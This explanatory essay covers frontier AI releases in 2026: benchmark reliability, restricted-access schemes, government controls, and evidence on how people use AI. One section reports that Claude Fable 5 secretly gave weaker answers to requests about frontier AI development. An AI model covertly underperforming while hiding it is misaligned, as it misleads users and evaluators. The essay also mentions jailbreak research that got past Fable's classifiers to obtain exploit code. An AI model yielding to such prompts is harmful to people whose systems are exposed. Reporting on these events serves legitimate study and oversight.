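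**What software to run around the model.** An agent needs a program, often called a harness or scaffold, that gives it the task and lets it use tools. Mythos Preview's results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of practical computing tasks, show how much this matters:

| Conditions | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's reported score, with different harnesses | 82% | 75.1% | 6.9 points |
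| Anthropic's own measurements, standard time limits | 82% | 68.3% | 13.7 points |
| Anthropic's own measurements, corrected tasks and four-hour limits | 92.1% | 75.3% | 16.8 points |

Mythos Preview leads in every row, but its lead in the last row is more than double its lead in the first. Anthropic warned that the first comparison was inexact.

Companies often copy competitors' scores from the competitors' own publications or from a public leaderboard. According to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic rarely run tests under identical conditions. The article gives GPT-6 Astra 64.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research, while Anthropic's November table gives the same model 68.1% on the same version of the test.

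OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra that month had similar problems. OpenAI reported that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, at about 5% of the cost. But according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. The leaderboard had excluded nine tasks in which Fable's safeguards flagged a request and a weaker fallback model took over. A customer with tasks like those would have received the weaker model's answers.

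Companies now put demonstrations in the same announcement as benchmark results. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it published a comparison table, reports from customers who had run their own tests, and a time-lapse video of the model finishing *Pokémon FireRed* using only screenshots. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with a harness that gave them extra help. For Fable 5.2, an engineer asked the model to write an operating system starting from an empty folder, which it did in eight days with more than 1,000 subagents.

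Independent testers remove some of these problems by running every model themselves. Artificial Analysis combines its results on several tests into a single index. On 28 October 2026 that index ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first, nine points above Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, 2026). Only selected users had access to Carbon at the time, so Google could present itself as the leader to investors, recruits and the press without serving the model to everyone.

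The lead lasted about two weeks, until Fable 5.2 took first place with a score of 65. Any paying customer could use Fable 5.2, but few would want to use it in the way that produced the score. O’Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that the model took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task and wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median model. It took more than four minutes to begin an answer. That speed might be acceptable for an overnight check of a large program but not for a conversation. Anthropic recommends starting with the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday work.

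### How scores can mislead

Even a carefully run test can give a misleading result if the model has seen the questions. Developers train models on text from the internet, where public benchmarks are posted. Anthropic examined this problem, known as contamination, for Mythos Preview.

SWE-bench, a group of coding tests, takes its problems from public software projects, so the solutions are often public too. Anthropic checked for memorised answers by having a Claude model compare each submitted solution with the official one and estimate the probability that the submission was copied from memory. The Claude model looked for signs such as identical comments or code that a competent programmer wouldn't necessarily write. In one case Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then reproduced the official solution's helper functions exactly.

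Anthropic then removed every problem that any of the compared models seemed to have memorised and scored the models again. At its reference setting, this removed between 8% and 15% of each test. Mythos Preview had originally led the older Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and 24.4 on the harder SWE-bench Pro, and its lead shrank by at most 3.5 points. Memorisation may have helped, but it can't account for most of the improvement. Anthropic used its own model to check its own model, but it tried the full range of settings and found a substantial lead at each one.

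Anthropic found that most of the questions and answers in CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, were in Mythos Preview's training data. It changed 100 of the questions so that they had different answers but were about as difficult. The model did better on the altered questions than on the originals, so it had probably not relied on remembered answers. Anthropic also found many of the images from another test, MMMU-Pro, in the training data, but it couldn't write enough equivalent questions, so it published no score for that test.

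The quickest way to avoid contamination is to test models on new questions. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, held after its training data ended, while Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. But an olympiad has only six problems, and companies will soon train on them too.

Companies can also raise a score by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. The paper found that the site let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4.

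Entering several versions of a model and publishing only the best score would inflate scores even if all the versions were the same. Each score depends partly on which people happened to vote and what they asked, so the highest of many scores is likely to be a lucky one. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The margin of error was about 20 points in each direction. If a company entered 27 identical copies with that much random error and kept the best, its published score would on average be about 20 points too high.

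In practice the versions differ, so part of the gain from choosing the best is real. When the researchers submitted two variants of a larger model, they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The paper's simulations are less helpful for judging the size of the effect, since one passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants and another reports about 50 points from testing 20.

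Chatbot Arena also gave some companies much more data than others. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received less than 30%. To measure the effect of this data, the researchers trained versions of one model on different mixtures. On a test that closely tracks the Arena's rankings, the model won 23.5% of its comparisons with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. The extra data did little for other tasks, so the model had mostly become better at pleasing people who vote on Chatbot Arena.

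Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site and began the study after noticing that one of them appeared less often than competitors' models. They disclosed this, and anyone could repeat their experiment of submitting identical copies of a model. The site's organisers disputed parts of the paper.

### Why developers and buyers still use them

Singh and colleagues wanted Chatbot Arena to publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time, but they did not recommend giving up on leaderboards. They credited benchmarks with showing whether a new idea works better than an old one and with influencing which research gets funded. Without shared tests, buyers would have to compare demonstrations that the companies chose themselves.

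Flawed tests can also rank models correctly. A bias that adds a few points doesn't matter much when one model is 24 points ahead, as Mythos Preview was on SWE-bench Pro. The risk of a wrong ranking is greatest when the leading models have similar scores, which is also when companies care most about being first.

A customer with access to several models can avoid the problem by trying them on its own work. Only a small group can do this with a model like Carbon or Mythos Preview, so published scores matter most for the models that the fewest people can check. Independent testers with special access, such as Artificial Analysis and the UK's AI Security Institute, are the best remedy so far.

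### Scores against paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on work closer to what customers pay for. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis, each with the client's instructions, the necessary files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good.

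| Date | Best agent | Projects completed to standard | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

In October 2025 many models did very well on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but the best agent completed only about six of 240 projects, worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Almost half of the agents' work was poor, and more than a third was incomplete. One agent made an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. A launch that led with those test scores would have been very misleading about how much paid work the models could do.

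The gap has since narrowed quickly, though the first two rows are not exactly comparable. The original tests allowed each agent $30 of computing per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July the organisers had raised this to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and were using better agent software, with a second agent to criticise the first one's work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* presents this as a fairer measure of what the models could do, and says the effect of spending more needs further study. Fable 5.1, released only two months before Fable 5.2, scored 17.9% in Anthropic's November table, so the latest jump is probably due mostly to the model.

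The table also suggests that ordinary benchmarks predict this kind of progress poorly. Fable 5.2 beat Opus 5.5 by less than four points on FrontierCode and was almost level with it on one measure of office work, but it completed nearly twice as many projects on the Remote Labor Index. Small differences on the index mean little, because the gap between Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%) is one project.

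The index is expensive to run because people have to do the judging. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, adjusted to match human verdicts on earlier models. It put the models in nearly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.25%. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and unfinished, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.

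Even 41.3% doesn't mean that AI could replace two-fifths of freelancers, because the projects exclude work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried these two models and four others on tasks from its own staff's work, and found that none met the standard it expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores at the time.

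If Fable 5 had used its full $150 allowance on the median project in July, the client would have saved $50 compared with hiring the professional. Clients would also have had to check the work, which wasn't good enough in 84% of cases.

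## The case for limiting who gets the model

A model that finds flaws in a bank's software can help the bank fix them or help a thief break in. People who favour limited access argue that when an ability helps attackers as much as defenders, developers should give it to defenders first, and to everyone else only once they can offer a version that is hard to misuse.

For software, the main argument for limiting access is that it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can use the model to find them. Once a company has fixed a flaw and its users have installed the fix, attackers can no longer exploit it, so each week that only defenders have the model should leave fewer flaws for attackers to find later. This only works if attackers have no equally good model, nobody in the chosen group leaks access, and the fixes reach users before the head start ends. It works less well in biology,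 because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a browser update. Limiting access to a model's biological skills mostly means keeping them from people who would misuse them for as long as possible.

### GPT-2 and its stages

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights, and published only a version with 124 million. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates of Brown University had already published their own copy in August, which they trained with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

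Altman later regretted how OpenAI had worded its warning. Many people remember the episode as a company calling a fairly harmless text generator too dangerous to release, and critics have brought it up in response to most similar warnings since.

GPT-2 is weak evidence on whether withholding a model prevents harm, since a text generator of that quality probably wouldn't have done much harm. It does show that a decision to withhold can be easy to reverse. OpenAI lost nine months by waiting, but it could never have recalled the weights once they were public. The Brown copy also shows that a head start lasts only until somebody else can afford to build an equivalent model.

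### Mythos Preview

Anthropic had more concrete reasons for caution in 2026. Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the company saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before making it widely available to staff, in case it damaged the company's systems. Staff began using it on 24 February. In tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

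On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would offer the model only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. It called the scheme Project Glasswing and later extended it to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safety conditions for its models, did not require this decision, according to a footnote in the model's system card. Under that policy, the company judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. It therefore gave up sales that its own rules allowed, which is some evidence that it meant the warning. The public's protection also depended on the judgement of a few executives, who could have decided the other way without breaking any promise.

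The AI Security Institute's tests that month confirmed that the skills were real. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported a later Anthropic test in which Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on an already public flaw in the core of Windows. Like the attacks that GLM-5.3 built from Firefox's published fixes, this one would threaten anyone who had not yet updated.

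### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once its safeguards were good enough. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5 for all customers and Claude Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners. They are the same model with different safeguards. A request to Fable 5 goes through these steps:

1. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems separate from the main model, check the request and the answer for signs of hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation.
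2. If they flag something, they stop Fable from answering, and the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. The user sees a notice.
3. Anthropic keeps all the traffic for 30 days, so that it can look for misuse spread over many requests that seem innocent one at a time.

Anthropic lifts some of these safeguards for vetted groups. Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5 for cybersecurity work that Fable would route to Opus. Anthropic also planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected biologists while keeping the cyber ones. Lifting safeguards by field is more precise than granting or refusing a customer full access, since a vaccine researcher doesn't need a model that can break into networks.

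According to Anthropic, the classifiers stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate varied widely between users because Fable at first passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that, the day after launch, even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch.

Some of this over-blocking was deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers then reaches only the requests in that margin. The company worries most about a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Outside testers had found none after more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, though the AI Security Institute had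 made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic says it probably cannot make any model immune to such tricks, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them.

The 30-day rule was a problem for customers with confidential data. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reported that Anthropic could keep flagged traffic for up to two years, and that Microsoft had restricted internal use of the model because of the rule. Anthropic has since built a system that monitors data stored on the customer's own infrastructure, and by November was testing it with companies such as Salesforce and Stripe.

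Anthropic has also relaxed the filters with each version. Axios reported that the company promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions with Fable 5.1 in September, and said some users could see about 60% fewer on cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports further cuts of about 40% for biology and 60% for cybersecurity with Fable 5.2 in November. Multiplied together, these figures would mean that Fable now blocks about a tenth as many biology requests and a sixth as many cybersecurity requests as it did in June, but this estimate is uncertain because the company measured the cuts differently.

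Anthropic says the safeguards in 5.2 are as robust as before. The company would probably say this whether or not it was true, but better classifiers can block fewer harmless requests without letting more dangerous ones through. The original filters were crude enough to leave room for that improvement.

Access to Mythos has widened too. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for access through two verification programmes, and Mythos costs the same as Fable. A company that subscribes to Claude Enterprise can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining a programme, through Claude Security, a tool that scans the company's code for flaws. The company gets the model's results but not unrestricted use of the model, so the tool is a form of limited access delivered as a finished product.

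The best sign that the head start has helped comes from Mozilla, which has used successive Claude models to find flaws in Firefox. Brian Grinstead, an engineer there, said each round had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find", but he said Mythos 5.2 had found roughly twice as many as Mythos 5.1. In Anthropic's own test on 1,829 known flaws, Mythos 5.1 rediscovered 78.3% and Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%. A stronger model finds flaws that a weaker one missed, so defenders need a new head start with each generation.

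### The limit on people building rival models

Fable 5 had one more restriction, and reports of it caused an outcry within hours of the launch. When someone asked for help with frontier AI development, such as the systems used to train large models, Fable would give a deliberately weaker answer without telling them. Anthropic had described the restriction on page 13 of a 319-page system card, so the critics who called it secret were only partly right. The company estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

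Anthropic's reasons for the hidden limit on Claude Fable 5 were that recent models can speed up the development of their successors and that its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the limit "appalling" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it gave far more weight to the argument that safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Researchers also worried about evaluations, because anyone who measures a model's abilities needs to know whether those abilities are being limited.

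The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but made it visible, so that Fable passes such requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user, as it does with questions about hacking.

Anthropic applied part of the limit to the 5.2 models during training. Help Net Security reports that the company held certain research skills, such as designing better language model architectures, to about the level of Opus 5.5 without reducing ordinary programming ability. Because Fable and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, vetted users do not get stronger research skills either. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the evaluator METR tested an earlier version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR also estimated that a newer, unreleased model was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research by a factor of about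 1.9.

Anthropic publishes this limit, but it may not belong in the same argument as the limits on hacking. Hospitals and browser makers benefit when attackers get a flaw-finding model late, but it is much harder to say who besides Anthropic benefits when other laboratories get a research assistant late. Anthropic argues on safety grounds that it should not speed up developers who may be less careful. That argument depends on the company's claim to be more careful than they are, which it has an obvious interest in believing.

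### When governments decide

Until June 2026, American developers chose for themselves who got access to their models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, told several agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold in a classified test. Developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and would work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence.

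Ten days later, on 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable or Mythos anywhere. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

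The government acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, a shareholder in Anthropic. They had found a way to prompt Fable into identifying several software flaws and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the method a narrow trick that revealed nothing special, and warned that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. The company later reported that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's downloadable Kimi K2.7.

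The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also promised to give officials earlier access to its strongest models and to provide staff to help with their tests.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting a common way to judge such incidents. They propose to score a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The first criterion is close to the marginal-risk test that Kapoor and colleagues had proposed for open models. By that test, Amazon's technique would have scored very low.

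The Trump administration next asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer or that it would start with around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman called it "bad news" when the limited preview began on 26 June. By 8 July the administration had agreed to a broad launch.

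The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after 12 June no company could treat a government request as voluntary. It says the administration finished the framework in August but would not publish it. The centre accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, even though it is a liberal think tank that regularly opposes Trump. It wants Congress to attach conditions such as disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, if a law sets out a fair and transparent process. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the American arrangement the worst version of a licensing regime, because the government acted after the launch and without an agreed threshold.

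The EU wrote its powers into law in advance. Since 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can read those rules before they launch a model, whereas in the United States they have to guess at the rules. A cautious company there will probably ask for permission.

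### Objections, and how far the replies go

Brockman has objected that defenders who aren't given access lose time. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* made the same complaint about the government's process, saying it keeps the best tools from the people who need them. Hugging Face had this problem during the July break-in, even though it belongs on any list of important defenders.

The reply is that not every defender needs the model. If the company that makes an operating system finds and fixes a flaw, every hospital that runs the system benefits, including those outside Glasswing. Giving access to a few dozen maintainers of widely used software can therefore protect a very large number of people. But it doesn't protect a hospital's own badly configured network or software that a utility wrote itself. The June executive order asks agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local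 utilities get access to AI security tools, but these organisations are the least likely to have staff who could use them.

A developer that wants to help the defenders who don't have access has to keep giving it to more of them, as Anthropic has done, and has little time to do so. If open models stayed four to seven months behind in cyber skills, as the AI Security Institute estimated, attackers could expect a downloadable model as strong as Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. After that, continuing to limit the same skills would mainly hold back defenders who obey the rules.

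Limited access also concentrates power in whoever decides who gets the model. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic lets itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering others, so the frontier still advances and the imbalance grows. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democrats. Nobody has alleged that this has happened, but outsiders would find it hard to tell with an unpublished framework.

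Supporters can answer that the alternative in April was to give the same capabilities to anyone with a credit card, including criminals. That is a good argument for restricting hacking capabilities for a few months. It doesn't justify secret criteria, because a developer can vet customers under published rules with a right of appeal. Anthropic's verification programmes are a step towards this, since organisations can apply instead of waiting for an invitation, but the company still decides who gets access.

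People have suspected since GPT-2 that withholding a model works as advertising. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is a boast about its abilities, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing to sell its shares. Anthropic may also have given up less than it seems by holding back Mythos Preview. It planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks because it wasn't sure it could meet demand. It might not have been able to serve Mythos Preview to everyone in April either, especially as that model cost more than twice as much per token.

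Still, a warning can be good publicity and also true. Independent testers confirmed the abilities that Anthropic warned about, but nobody had similarly confirmed GPT-2's supposed threat to the news. It is reasonable to discount future warnings of this kind heavily unless an outside body with access to the model has found the same danger.

### No product until superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence is an extreme case of restricted release. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said its only goal and only product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, and that it would sell nothing until it had built one. They argued that this would free their work on safety and capability from the pressure of product launches and quarterly results. By late 2025 the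 company had raised about $3 billion and released no model.

By November 2025, Sutskever had softened the plan. He told Dwarkesh Patel that going straight to superintelligence was still the default, and that it was good for a laboratory to stay out of the daily race for customers. But he said the company might change course because superintelligence could take much longer to build than expected, and because it is valuable for people to see powerful AI at work. He argued that governments, companies and the public find it hard to imagine a system much stronger than today's, so essays about one won't prepare them. He had come to give more weight to releasing AI gradually and in advance. Even on the direct route, he expected the company to release its system in steps, which left open how strong the first release should be.

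This is a large concession, because the original plan treated the market mainly as a distraction. Sutskever now thought that people needed to use, or at least see, such systems before the strongest ones arrived.

Sutskever was less worried about money. He said that other laboratories have much larger budgets but use much of their computing to serve customers and develop products, so the gap in research is smaller than it looks. He seems to have been too optimistic, since Anthropic's later accounts show that serving customers took only a minor share of its computing bill. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was also more than five times what Safe Superintelligence had raised when he spoke. A laboratory with no product has to keep persuading investors to fund its research, while its competitors can also use money from customers.

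## Does wide use turn capability into impact?

Safe Superintelligence plans to change the world before it has a single customer. OpenAI's case for ChatGPT starts from the opposite idea, that a capability matters only through what people do with it. Splitting impact into parts makes the disagreement easier to test:

impact = number of users × tasks per user × gain per task over what they would have done anyway

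A free assistant mainly raises the number of users. A coding agent or an API reaches fewer people but can do more for each of them. Impact also depends on what people would have done without the model, which is easy to forget because a developer's records show only what they did with it.

In a hypothetical example, a public assistant saves 900 million people two minutes each a week compared with having no tool, and a professional tool saves 10 million people three hours each. Both save 30 million hours a week. But the casual users already had a search engine, which could have answered many of their quick questions. If search would have saved them 90 seconds of the two minutes, and saved the professionals 15 minutes of their three hours, the assistant adds 7.5 million hours a week and the professional tool adds 27.5 million.

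| | Assistant for the public | Tool for professional work |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 900 million | 10 million |
| Time each user saves per week | 2 minutes | 3 hours |
| Total time saved | 30 million hours | 30 million hours |
| Time a search engine would have saved each user | 90 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Time that AI adds per user | 30 seconds | 2 hours 45 minutes |
| Total time that AI adds | 7.5 million hours | 27.5 million hours |

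The consumer product loses three-quarters of its apparent impact, while the professional tool loses a twelfth. This difference depends almost entirely on the assumption that search would have saved casual users 90 seconds. If it would have saved them only 10 seconds, the two products would tie again at 27.5 million hours. So the case for wide use depends on how much people use an assistant for things a search engine couldn't have given them.

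Search is the better baseline for asking whether AI helps people, but a developer that wants to know what its own release contributed should compare it with the next best model. Someone who lost ChatGPT in 2026 could switch to Gemini, and a programmer who lost Claude Code could switch to Codex. Almost any single release adds little compared with a rival's AI, and the same difficulty arises in measuring the marginal risk of open models.

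### What the overhang figures measure

OpenAI's figures on the capability overhang are the best-known attempt to measure depth of use. In *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), the company counted reasoning tokens, the text a model writes while working out an answer, only for subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, who all pay $20 a month. The subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many of these tokens as the median subscriber, and almost three times as many per message. Heavy users therefore seem to send a little over twice as many messages and to ask for more in each one. OpenAI's own employees averaged 15 times as much reasoning as the typical subscriber.

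The threefold gap between countries also comes from data on Plus subscribers, with the highest averages in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam. Osborne inferred from this that income doesn't explain everything. But according to OpenAI's note on method, $20 is a larger share of most people's income in poorer countries, so the few who pay it may be unusually keen. Pakistan's ranking could therefore partly reflect who subscribes there, not how Pakistanis in general use AI. The comparison also leaves out non-paying users, who are the great majority in every country.

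Reasoning tokens are a weak measure of value. A model that struggles with a puzzle uses more of them than one that solves it quickly, and a more efficient model would make everyone's use look shallower without making anyone worse off. ChatGPT often sets the length of its reasoning automatically, so the count partly depends on OpenAI's settings. OpenAI also compared two groups of users with each other rather than with what AI can do, and it concedes in a footnote that the measure does not capture the true ceiling.

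The figures for employees are more persuasive because they don't depend on tokens. Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise at least once a month, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. Their employers had already paid, so price wasn't the obstacle. Some of them may have had no data to analyse, but almost any office job probably involves looking things up. OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But the workers estimated their own savings, and people whose jobs suit AI probably both use more features and save more time.

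OpenAI has a good deal to gain from the finding, because the company presents the overhang as a reason for governments to use more of its services through OpenAI for Countries. Osborne runs this programme, which sells or arranges training, school licences and data centres. Eleven countries had signed up by January 2026, including Estonia, which has put ChatGPT Edu into every secondary school.

The company calls access "the admission ticket" and says people also need the ability and the incentive to put AI to work, so it isn't claiming that reach equals impact. That concession is awkward for a strategy whose main achievement so far is a billion weekly users.

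### What people do in each channel

The best public evidence about a consumer assistant comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Harvard and Duke. The researchers used software to classify a sample of messages so that nobody had to read them. By July 2025, about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT, and use was growing faster in lower-income countries. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work. Only 4.2% were about programming, according to a summary of the study by the United Nations University.

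About a quarter of the messages sought information, such as facts about a product or a recipe, which Chatterji and colleagues considered a very close substitute for web search. Another quarter or so asked for help with writing, and a slightly larger share asked for practical guidance, including teaching. A search engine can find a sample cover letter but can't rewrite the user's own, so the 90-second assumption is too harsh for much of what people do with ChatGPT. It may be about right for information seeking, the fastest-growing use. These data predate most of ChatGPT's agent features, and use has probably changed since.

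Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, covers both the Claude app and the API. It distinguishes augmentation, in which the user learns, gets feedback or goes back and forth with Claude on a task (Anthropic, 2026), from automation, in which the user hands the task over. In September 2025, Anthropic found automation in 77% of business uses of its API, compared with about 50% of uses in the app.

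In March 2026 Anthropic reported that coding was still moving from the app to automated work through the API, while people used the app for a wider range of tasks. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of the app's traffic in February, down from 24% in November. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that augmentation had risen slightly to 53% of conversations in the app. It also reported that automation had fallen sharply in the API data, partly because Anthropic had changed how it classified the work, so the 77% figure is a poor guide to the present level. The two channels are also becoming less distinct, because people in the app can now delegate whole tasks to Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Anthropic (2026) grouped Cowork with chat in its June report.

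The first term of the formula also fails for API use. A company that sorts 10,000 complaints with a model overnight is one customer, and the people who complained may never know that a model was used. Counting users therefore greatly understates the API's importance, and counting tasks would be fairer.

The use of downloadable models is also hard to measure. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), cites a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6% of consumers who use AI used open models. The true figure is probably higher, because people would rarely recognise an open model inside someone else's product.

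One finding in the March index supports the consumer strategy. People who had used Claude for longer attempted more valuable tasks and got a successful answer more often, by about 10% according to PPC Land. Anthropic thinks they have learned better habits. People who got little out of Claude may also have stopped using it, which would make the remaining long-term users look more skilled. But if part of the effect is learning, ChatGPT's users should also gain more per task with practice, which supports Brockman's description of its billion users as an investment.

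### Trials of AI tutors

About a tenth of ChatGPT messages ask for teaching or tutoring, so education is a major use of consumer assistants. It is also where researchers can best test the formula, because a school can give a tool to some classes at random and then examine all the students without it. Researchers report the difference in scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile.

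Today's models can teach. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and tested them before and after on questions for the GRE, a US graduate school admissions exam. The tutors saw each student's earlier mistakes but not the questions on the second test. Students gained as much from the AI tutors as from the human ones. But everyone assigned to a tutor in this experiment got a lesson, which isn't guaranteed when a school or an app store offers one.

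*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in ordinary classrooms at 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where struggling students already attended daily maths sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In randomly selected grades, students spent these sessions on Khan Academy, a free practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo one click away. Khanmigo asks guiding questions instead of giving the answer. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching and software.

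The students with Khanmigo gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy without AI. Although 96% of them messaged the tutor at least once, the median student sent it nothing on two-thirds of the days they practised, and used it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The rest were mostly bare answers and clicks on suggested prompts.

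These students had the hardware they needed, free access to the tutor, time set aside by the school and a teacher in the room. But it was up to them to ask for help, and most didn't. Khan Academy's leaders have called the tutor "a non-event" for most students, and the organisation has redesigned it to start automatically during practice.

Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, drew a more hopeful lesson. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he stressed the estimated gain of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation. At roughly $15 per student a year, that would be a good result for a school. However, the estimate covers the whole programme, and Oreopoulos and Low think the gains probably came from the extra practice.

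Other schools have had less success even in getting students to spend the intended time. LA School Report describes a June 2026 study, by a Stanford centre, of another AI tutoring programme in which students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

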